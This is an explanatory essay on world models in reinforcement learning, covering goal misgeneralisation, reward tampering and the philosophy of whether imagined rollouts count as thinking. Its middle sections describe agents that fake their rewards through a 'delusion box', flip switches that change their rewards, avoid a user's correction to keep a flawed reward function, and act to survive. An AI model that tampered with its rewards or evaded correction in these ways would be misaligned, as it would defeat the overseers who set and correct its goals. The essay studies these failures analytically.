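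*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the evaluator a "firewall". The evaluator rejects the generator's bad proposals without changing the generator, so the computing time spent on those proposals is wasted. An agent heading for an impossible state is treating that state as a step towards defeating the monster, though it may seem to have abandoned that goal. When the evaluator rejects the state as a target, the agent resumes progress towards the goal.

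### A wrong goal with accurate predictions

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without misjudging what its actions do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were maximising a different reward.

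The substitute goal varied from game to game. Agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of the keys.

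The reward function was correct in all of these experiments, but the training levels did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues then looked at the value network, or critic. It gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned something closer to "reach the wall".

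None of these agents had a world model, but an accurate one would not necessarily have prevented the problem. A perfect model of movement can predict where every jump will land and whether the agent will touch the coin, but not whether the coin or the wall earned the points, because the two always came together in training. A learned reward predictor could attach the points to either and still fit every recording. If it attached them to the wall, better predictions of movement would only help the agent reach the wall. Even with a correct reward predictor, a policy trained in imagination could learn to move right if every imagined level had its coin at the end. A search at decision time could find a misplaced coin if it looked far enough ahead and the reward predictor recognised the coin.

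### Rewards that the agent can alter

Unlike a CoinRun agent, the agents in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) can change their own score. They are idealised learners with unlimited computing power. In the thought experiment, everything an agent observes passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to show it anything.

An agent that maximises reward will set the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using the box. Using the box is then worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The box wins when

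P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be only about 67% sure. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will fake those observations, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions will make its inputs perfectly predictable. Ring and Orseau argue that only an agent that seeks knowledge will refrain from using the box constantly, because faked observations teach it nothing about the outside world.

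In the same setup, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it collects the faked reward only while its code stays intact. None of this requires a false prediction, since the agent is right that the box will raise its reward. A better world model would make it better at finding the box.

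One response is to have the agent predict the future as usual but evaluate it with its current reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea to work by Schmidhuber in 2007 and illustrates it with a grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. By mistake, its reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Passing the user corrects the function, and the agent can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reward maximiser uses the switches to make both rewarding, then collects everything. An agent that scores plans by its current reward function gains nothing from the switches themselves, because flipping them does not bring more rocks to the goal area.

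Such an agent's behaviour towards the user depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it predicts that a corrected reward function would make it stop gathering rocks, it avoids the user and so keeps the mistaken function. If it plans as though its current reward function will control all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and ends up gathering diamonds.

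The reply removes a motive for tampering, but the agent still plans with its current reward function, and Everitt and colleagues say that the reply doesn't solve the problem of specifying a good one. If the wheel loader scored its plans with its current reward predictor, it would still spill rocks beside the truck. A learned predictor can also bring the tampering back. The argument assumes that reward depends on the state of the world and not on the settings of the reward function. Suppose the training data include episodes in which someone flipped a switch and the recorded rewards went up. A predictor whose inputs include the switch may learn that flipping it leads to high reward, and an agent that scores plans with this predictor will have a reason to flip it.

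The agent might also give its reward function false input without changing the function itself, for instance by taping pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base rewards on what the agent believes about the world rather than on what it sees. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures should not believe the diamonds are real. This works only if the reward function decodes the agent's beliefs correctly. One version of a model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the first encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent could also steer itself into internal states that the reward function decodes incorrectly, much as the Doom controller steered its simulator's memory.

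An agent also needs accurate beliefs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone whose goal of drying his hair never changes, but who shoots himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### False belief or wrong goal?

An agent acting on a false belief can look like an agent pursuing a different goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a related result: whenever a model wrongly ranks one policy above another, there is a substitute reward function that gives the same wrong ranking of those two policies in the real environment, with no error about what actions do. Every exploitable model error can therefore be redescribed as reward hacking.

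To construct the substitute reward, the proof counts how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real environment, giving later visits less weight, and subtracts the better policy's counts from the worse one's. The reward is therefore positive for actions the worse policy takes more often and negative for actions the better policy takes more often, so the worse policy always scores higher. In the fork example with a true success rate of 0.2, the model ranked the risky path above the safe one, although the safe one was better. A reward of +1 for choosing the risky path and −1 for choosing the safe one produces the same ranking. The substitute has to match the model's mistake on only one pair of policies, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent contains any such reward.

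The reverse does not hold, because some wrong goals can't be redescribed as errors about what happens next. For example, an agent might earn a point whenever it presses a green button, wherever it is. A wrong reward function that rewards pressing the red button instead reverses the ranking of "always press green" and "always press red". No false belief about where the presses lead can do this, because the points don't depend on where the agent is. A false belief about which button earns points would produce the same behaviour, but that is an error in predicted reward, and the theorem deals only with predicted dynamics.

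At the fork, one agent might expect the intended prize of 5 with a probability of 0.5. Another might know that the true probability is 0.2 but value the prize at 12.5. Both calculate that the risky path is worth 2.025, and both would switch to the safe path if its reward were higher than that. An observer who sees only their choices at this fork cannot tell them apart, even by varying the safe path's reward.

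Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent was maximising some reward or following a fixed rule without a goal by comparing how well each explained its behaviour. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of having a goal to a policy that headed for the wrong square and 7% to one that got stuck. The test can distinguish an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing from one that is incompetent, but it can't show whether the cause is a wrong goal or a false belief. For example, an agent that wanted the coin but recognised it only beside the wall would also run to the end.

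Further experience can distinguish the two agents only if they are still learning, since a policy that has stopped learning will do the same thing in either case. After enough failures on the risky path, the agent with the false belief should switch to the safe path, while the agent that overvalues the prize should keep taking the risky one.

An observer with access to the model can compare the predicted chance of success with real outcomes and check the predicted reward separately. Researchers can also replace one component at a time. Sims and colleagues substituted perfect dynamics and the agents still failed, so errors in predicting what happens next could not be the cause.

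People can help with this too, if the question is specific enough. Their answers to RENEW's questions about realism correct a model's beliefs, whereas their answers about which outcome is better would shape an agent's goals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. They attribute its behaviour to a failure to model that anyone was there, though it might look like indifference to the person's safety.

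Some agents' predictions are harder to read than others'. MuZero's training does not require its latent states to match anything in the world. If it outputs only a value of 2.025 for the risky path, an observer can't tell whether that means a likely small prize or an unlikely large one. When a separate policy network chooses the actions, even readable predictions may not show what the agent will do. In CoinRun, for example, the critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the agent ran straight through it.

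## Do imagined rollouts count as thinking?

Researchers often describe these agents in mental terms. Dreamer practises "in imagination", Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player learned inside a "dream", and developers say a language model is "thinking" when it writes out its reasoning before an answer. Whether these words are more than metaphors depends on what thinking is, and people who argue about it are often asking different questions.

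Some people who ask whether imagined rollouts count as thinking want to know whether they count as planning, in Bush and colleagues' sense of choosing actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Others want to know whether the rollouts are about anything. A fireball on the screen changes the numbers in a latent state, but those numbers may not mean "fireball" to the agent in the way the word does to a reader. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and it is part of what they mean by understanding. Still others are asking about consciousness, meaning whether running a rollout feels like anything to the agent.

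Whether a system plans, whether it has thoughts with content, and whether it is conscious can have different answers. A route finder plans by comparing thousands of routes and picking the fastest, but few people would say that it understands what a road is. Someone who remembers that it is Tuesday has a thought with content but isn't planning anything. A person with toothache is conscious of the pain whether or not they have decided what to do about it. People also don't have to be conscious of everything that guides their thoughts. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018) describes thinkers who avoid a hypothesis because of a quick distaste whose influence they don't notice.

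Consciousness is the hardest of these to investigate in imagined rollouts, because experiments on them have measured scores, predictions and plans rather than experience. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what an AI system would need in order to have experiences that feel good or bad, and he treats consciousness as a separate condition.

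### Searle's rainstorm

The best-known argument that running a program is not enough for thought is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand out in reply to the ones that come in. He identifies the symbols only by their shape. With good enough rules, his answers to questions about a story could pass for a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

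Searle thinks people who disagree with him are confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

World models fit the first half of this argument, since the fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated Doom didn't burn anyone. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) makes much the same point about the model of the world in a planning animal's brain. The model can't be a complete replica, or the little hot stove in the animal's head would burn the little finger that touched it.

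The rainstorm analogy does not rule out planning by an agent with a world model, because the model simulates the agent's environment, not its planning. A Doom rollout simulates fireballs, and nobody claims that it contains fire. The claim is that an agent plans when it runs such simulations and acts on the results. A weather service's simulated storm contains no water, but it provides a real forecast that a harbour master can use to decide whether to close the port. In the same way, the imagined fireballs determined which controllers the evolution strategy kept, and so how the agent moved in the real game. MuZero uses simulated futures more directly, choosing its next move based on the visit counts from its search.

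Searle could accept this. He grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he could likewise grant that a machine has planning capacities but no intentionality. He would object to the further claim that the rollouts represent the environment, if that means they are about fireballs for the agent itself.

### Who gives the numbers their meaning?

Searle would probably reply with his argument about information processing, which is supposed to be something brains and computers do and rainstorms don't. He argues that if processing information requires understanding it, computers don't do it. If it doesn't, then thermostats, stomachs and hurricanes process information too, and any meaning comes from the people who interpret the results. On this view, a latent state is about a fireball only because Ha and Schmidhuber could decode it into a picture and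 recognise the fireball.

Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, which would link its symbols to real things. This did not change Searle's mind. He imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs. He knows neither fact and still only matches shapes. Similarly, a person with enough paper and time could work through MuZero's arithmetic for a chess move without learning that the numbers had anything to do with chess.

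The usual answer comes from functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the job it does, whatever it is made of. The person in the Chinese room does only part of the job, so functionalists say that the whole system, including the rules and stored symbols, understands Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can deny that this shows the system doesn't understand, because a person might carry out a process without knowing what it achieves. Searle himself considers the suggestion that his head would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objects that the Chinese one would know only which squiggle follows which, and that if having inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough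 for understanding, his stomach would understand too.

Dennett's account of planning helps to distinguish MuZero from a stomach. He argues that an inner environment can rule out bad actions only if it contains a lot of information about the outer one, and that there must be an ordinary explanation of how the information got there and how it affects behaviour. For a trained world model, the explanation is that experience shaped its predictions and the agent acts on them. Even if nobody were left who could decode the latent states, the agent would still dodge real fireballs when its model was right and walk into them when it was wrong. A stomach has no states that stand for future meals and help it choose between them.

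*Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021), a philosophical paper on reinforcement learning, analyses how a predictive world model guides the choice of actions that maximise expected reward. It treats this as a question about representation.

None of this refutes Searle, who holds that links to the outside world add nothing to a program's understanding. He accepts that people understand things to different degrees, and says that he himself understands English better than French and French better than German, but he insists that a computer's understanding is zero. Dennett expects no such sharp line. He thinks evolution is full of competence without comprehension, and that comprehension is "partial and variable, even in our own species". He can therefore say that an agent plans competently without claiming that it understands its plans.

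The two also disagree about what could settle the matter. Searle allows that Martians with a different chemistry might understand, and calls this an empirical question, but he says that whatever they are made of must have the same power to cause understanding as a brain does. A functionalist will ask how anyone could detect that power if neither behaviour nor internal organisation counts as proof. Searle answers that we can tell with animals because they behave coherently and are made of stuff like ours, but the second reason wouldn't apply to Martians.

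### Trying out actions in the head

Dennett's planning animals belong to what he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) traces the idea through two of Dennett's books from the 1990s. Creatures on each higher storey have a better way of trying things out. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour fails. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures test actions internally first and discard the worst ones. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, above all words.

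Model-free agents are close to Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, and agents that test actions in a world model are close to his Popperian ones. As in Craik's earlier idea of a small-scale model in the head, the benefit is that a bad action tried in the model does no harm. But Dennett calls his creatures caricatures, and he says real Popperian creatures lack the understanding we assume when we picture a person who wisely looks before leaping.

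Dennett also describes intermediate cases. A rat that falls ill after eating something may avoid that food's smell from then on. It avoids the danger without another trial, as if it had consulted a model, but experimenters can easily trick it because it relies on the smell alone. Dennett suggests that simple Popperian creatures rank their options by immediate feelings of this kind. An agent's learned value function ranks options in a similar way, so the line between planning and well-trained habit may be less clear than his tower implies.

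The physiologist Germund Hesslow makes the bolder claim that human thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. His review, *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, sets out three assumptions. The brain can prepare an action while suppressing the movement. It can activate its sensory areas from within, much as real perception would. And a simulated action can produce the perceptions that would probably have followed the real one. Those perceptions can prompt another simulated action, so a person can go through a series of steps without moving.

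A Dreamer rollout has much the same structure. The actor picks an action that is never carried out in the environment, the model predicts a latent state of the kind a real frame would have produced, and the actor chooses its next action from that state.

Such a mechanism could explain a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman let rats explore a T-shaped maze with food at both ends, in a dark box on one side and a light box on the other. They then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats went straight to the light box. Hesslow's explanation is that a rat that starts to turn towards the dark box anticipates the sight of it, which is now frightening, and stops. A simple model-free learner that stored only the value of each turn would not have learned to avoid the dark box, because turning towards it had only ever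 led to food.

If Hesslow is right, rollouts share an important structure with human thought, but it doesn't follow that everything with this structure thinks. His evidence comes from brains, and Searle believes brains produce understanding through their biology. Hesslow also argues that simulation explains why people experience an inner world. But it could explain what that world contains and not why anyone experiences it, so a rollout might have the same structure and be unconscious.

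Imagined rollouts also differ from human mental simulation. Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, notes that some human simulations are noisy and incomplete and take several seconds to run. Most planning agents, including MuZero, need many very fast simulations.

### Imagination and agency

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, argues that neural networks can do some of what earlier philosophers credited to the imagination. He starts from a list by Jerry Fodor, who thought that rational thought requires abilities that learning by association can't explain. These include producing an example of an abstract category, combining familiar ideas into new ones, and using simulated experience to make decisions in new situations. David Hume had assigned such tasks to the imagination in the eighteenth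 century, but admitted he couldn't explain how it performed them.

Most of Buckner's examples are image generators, but he extends the argument to agents that generate sequences of experience that never happened. An agent can learn from these sequences offline, which he compares to dreaming or daydreaming, or use them to choose the option that seems most likely to achieve its goal. His account therefore covers both imagination training and decision-time planning. His example is I2A, the agent that feeds rollouts into its policy. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes how this agent learns to interpret its model's predictions instead of following a fixed planning procedure.

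In his essay, Buckner discusses what the networks can do and doesn't argue that they are conscious. Some philosophers think imagination requires more than the right abilities. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, examines the view that AI lacks a necessary ingredient, such as consciousness or agency.

*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on Buckner's later book, disputes the evidence about abilities. It cites tests from 2023 and 2024 in which image systems confused simple relations. In one, people judged that only 22% of DALL-E 2's pictures matched prompts that described, for example, one object hanging over another. These tests covered old image generators, so they are weak evidence about agents that plan. The commentary also objects, more generally, that turning the idea of a bell into a picture of a bell does not explain how hearing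 a bell makes someone think of food, which is an example of what Fodor wanted explained, how past associations influence present thought.

The case for thinking is stronger for a world model than for an image generator. Training adjusts a world model's weights according to what followed what, and those weights then determine what it predicts next. Past sequences therefore influence a present rollout, although this doesn't show that the rollout is a thought.

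Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are real agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which copies correct answers, are not. Butlin draws the line there because reinforcement learning responds to how useful an output is for getting something else. By this standard, Dreamer's actor is an agent because it learns from the returns its actions bring, but a network trained only to predict the next frame would not be.

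*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that plan by searching ahead with a model of the environment are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". If MuZero moves its queen because its search found that other moves would lose the queen, the predicted loss looks like a reason for the move. A purely model-free program might make the same move because similar moves had worked in the past. Butlin's claim is about agency, so it doesn't imply that MuZero is conscious.

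### Thinking without a simulator

All these accounts connect thinking with predicted consequences. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines thinking without reference to prediction, as actions that earn no reward and leave the outside world unchanged but lead the agent to act in ways that bring more reward later.

A "thought MDP" adds a thought state τ and thought actions to a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual description of an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent's policy picks either an ordinary action or a thought action. An ordinary action changes only the environment's state s and may bring a reward, while a thought action changes only τ and brings no reward. A thought action still takes up a time step, so every later reward counts for a little less.

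Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in such a world never thinks. Suppose it did think, taking k thought actions before it acted. If V is the return it can expect once it has finished thinking, its return from the start is only

γᵏV

With γ = 0.9, two thoughts before acting reduce the return from V to 0.81V. A policy that took the same actions immediately would get V, so the policy that thinks first can't be optimal. An optimal policy already specifies the best action in every situation, so thinking can't improve it.

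The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent can always reach a positive one. Without the first assumption, an agent could use thinking to delay a penalty. At γ = 0.9, delaying a penalty of 1 by ten thoughts would discount it to about 0.35, and an agent that never stopped thinking would avoid it altogether.

Thinking is useful to agents that are still learning. When an agent improves its policy, it compares the value of each available action on the assumption that it will follow its old policy afterwards. It switches to a thought action that leads to thought state τ′ if

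γV(s, τ′) > Q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

The left side is the value of thinking first, discounted by one step, and the right side is the value of acting now and continuing in the old thought state. The condition can hold only if the agent already behaves better in τ′ than in τ.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. At first, the agent always walks left in one thought state and right in the other. Suppose it is in the left-walking state, three steps from a reward of 1. A single step to the right is worth nothing, because the agent would then turn back. Changing its thought state and walking right is worth 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73, so it learns to think first. Once it has also learned to walk right in its original thought state, going directly is worth 0.81, and it stops thinking. The agent first learned to go directly from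 positions near the reward, and after ten rounds of improvement it no longer thought at all.

Thinking helped in the corridor because it changed a whole series of later moves at once. At the earlier fork, a single choice decides everything, so thinking would not be worthwhile. An agent used to the safe path could switch directly to the risky one, which has a value of 2.025, but thinking first would reduce that value to about 1.82.

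An agent may also think several times in a row, provided each thought improves its behaviour enough to offset the delay. At γ = 0.9, one more thought has to raise the expected return by more than 11%. This threshold gives the agent a natural stopping point, which most search methods lack. MuZero, for example, runs a fixed number of simulations whether the move is obvious or difficult.

Hanna and Corrado show that none of this requires a world model, using an agent on a 5 × 5 grid. They first trained a network to imitate a character that wandered between two corners and output "A" before heading for the bottom right and "B" before heading for the top left. When they then rewarded the agent for visiting both corners in that order, it learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. The letters had no effect on the grid and predicted nothing, but they triggered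 skills the network already had. An identical network that couldn't output the letters learned much more slowly, and agents without the earlier training never learned the task.

Hanna and Corrado believe that reasoning in language models works in a similar way. The words a model writes before its answer don't count towards its score, but they change what it writes next. To test whether these words help, the researchers asked 11 language models to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy improved in every model when the prompt included intermediate steps, and in one it rose from 5% to 96%. However, the researchers had put the correct partial sums in the prompt, so the models only had to do the last addition. The experiment shows that correct intermediate steps help, but not that the models could have produced those steps themselves.

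MuZero's results parallel the proof that optimal agents don't think, since searching before each move helped it less by the end of training than earlier. But search kept much of its benefit in Go, which fits Hanna and Corrado's suggestion that thinking may be more useful to agents with limited capacity. Their model also assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, as in chess but not in driving.

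### Four cases

The table compares four systems at the moment when they choose an action.

| System | Plans before acting | Searches forward with a model (Butlin) | Thinks as an action (Hanna and Corrado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer after training | No | No | No |
| MuZero before a move | Yes | Yes | Only in a loose sense |
| Sokoban network | Probably | Unclear | No |
| WebDreamer before a click | Yes, one step ahead | Yes, one step ahead | In part |

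After training, Dreamer's actor chooses each action from the current latent state without comparing possible futures. If Dreamer had learned Tolman and Gleitman's maze and its reward predictor then learned that dark boxes were dangerous, the actor would keep turning towards the dark box until it had practised again in imagination. Any thinking that Dreamer does happens during that practice. Hamrick compares this kind of learning to the way people get better at throwing a ball by imagining the throw. Similarly, somebody who rehearses a speech the night before and then delivers it without reflection has thought about it, but not while speaking. On Buckner's account, Dreamer's practice is a use of imagination, so Dreamer is a Popperian creature while it trains but closer to a Skinnerian one when it acts.

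MuZero meets the definition of planning and has the forward search that Butlin connects with acting for reasons. It also fits Hanna and Corrado's informal description, because its simulations don't change the board and lead to better moves. In their formal model, however, the policy has to choose to think, and MuZero's designers made it search before every move.

Hesslow's hypothesis fits MuZero less well than it fits Dreamer, because MuZero's search doesn't need to simulate perception. This also makes it harder to say what MuZero's latent states represent. A functionalist can say that a latent state carries information about who is likely to win, but may have no grounds for saying that it represents a bishop. Searle would not regard either kind of content as understanding.

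**The Sokoban network.** Bush and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that the network plans, but weaker evidence that it evaluates its routes. The network has no separate simulator, but Dennett's argument doesn't require one, because he leaves open what form the inner environment takes. Whether the network searches forward with a model in Butlin's sense depends on whether connections that encode the effects of moves count as a model. Hanna and Corrado accept that the network plans but distinguish it from their own case, because its planning is part of how it computes an action, not an action it selects. The researchers forced the network to stand still to give it the extra time that helped it.

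WebDreamer scores each possible click by the page it predicts will follow. This is planning, though only one step ahead. Much like a thought action, the predicted text leaves the real page unchanged and can improve the choice of click, but the surrounding program controls when it is generated. A model that has learned through rewards when to reason and when to answer is a better example of Hanna and Corrado's idea. WebDreamer also has the forward search that Butlin describes, but the model it uses, GPT-4o, did not learn from rewards which clicks to choose, so it is less clear that his argument about agency applies.

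WebDreamer's predictions are the easiest of the four systems' internal states to read, because they are in English. In Dennett's tower, WebDreamer resembles a Gregorian creature, which thinks with words other people made. But Searle designed his Chinese room for systems like this, which produce sensible sentences by following rules. If WebDreamer predicts that clicking "Electronics" will show a list of hard drives, he would say that only the reader knows what a hard drive is. A functionalist would look at how the prediction affects the agent's choice. If WebDreamer had predicted a list of desk lamps, the option would have scored lower, and the agent would probably have clicked something else.
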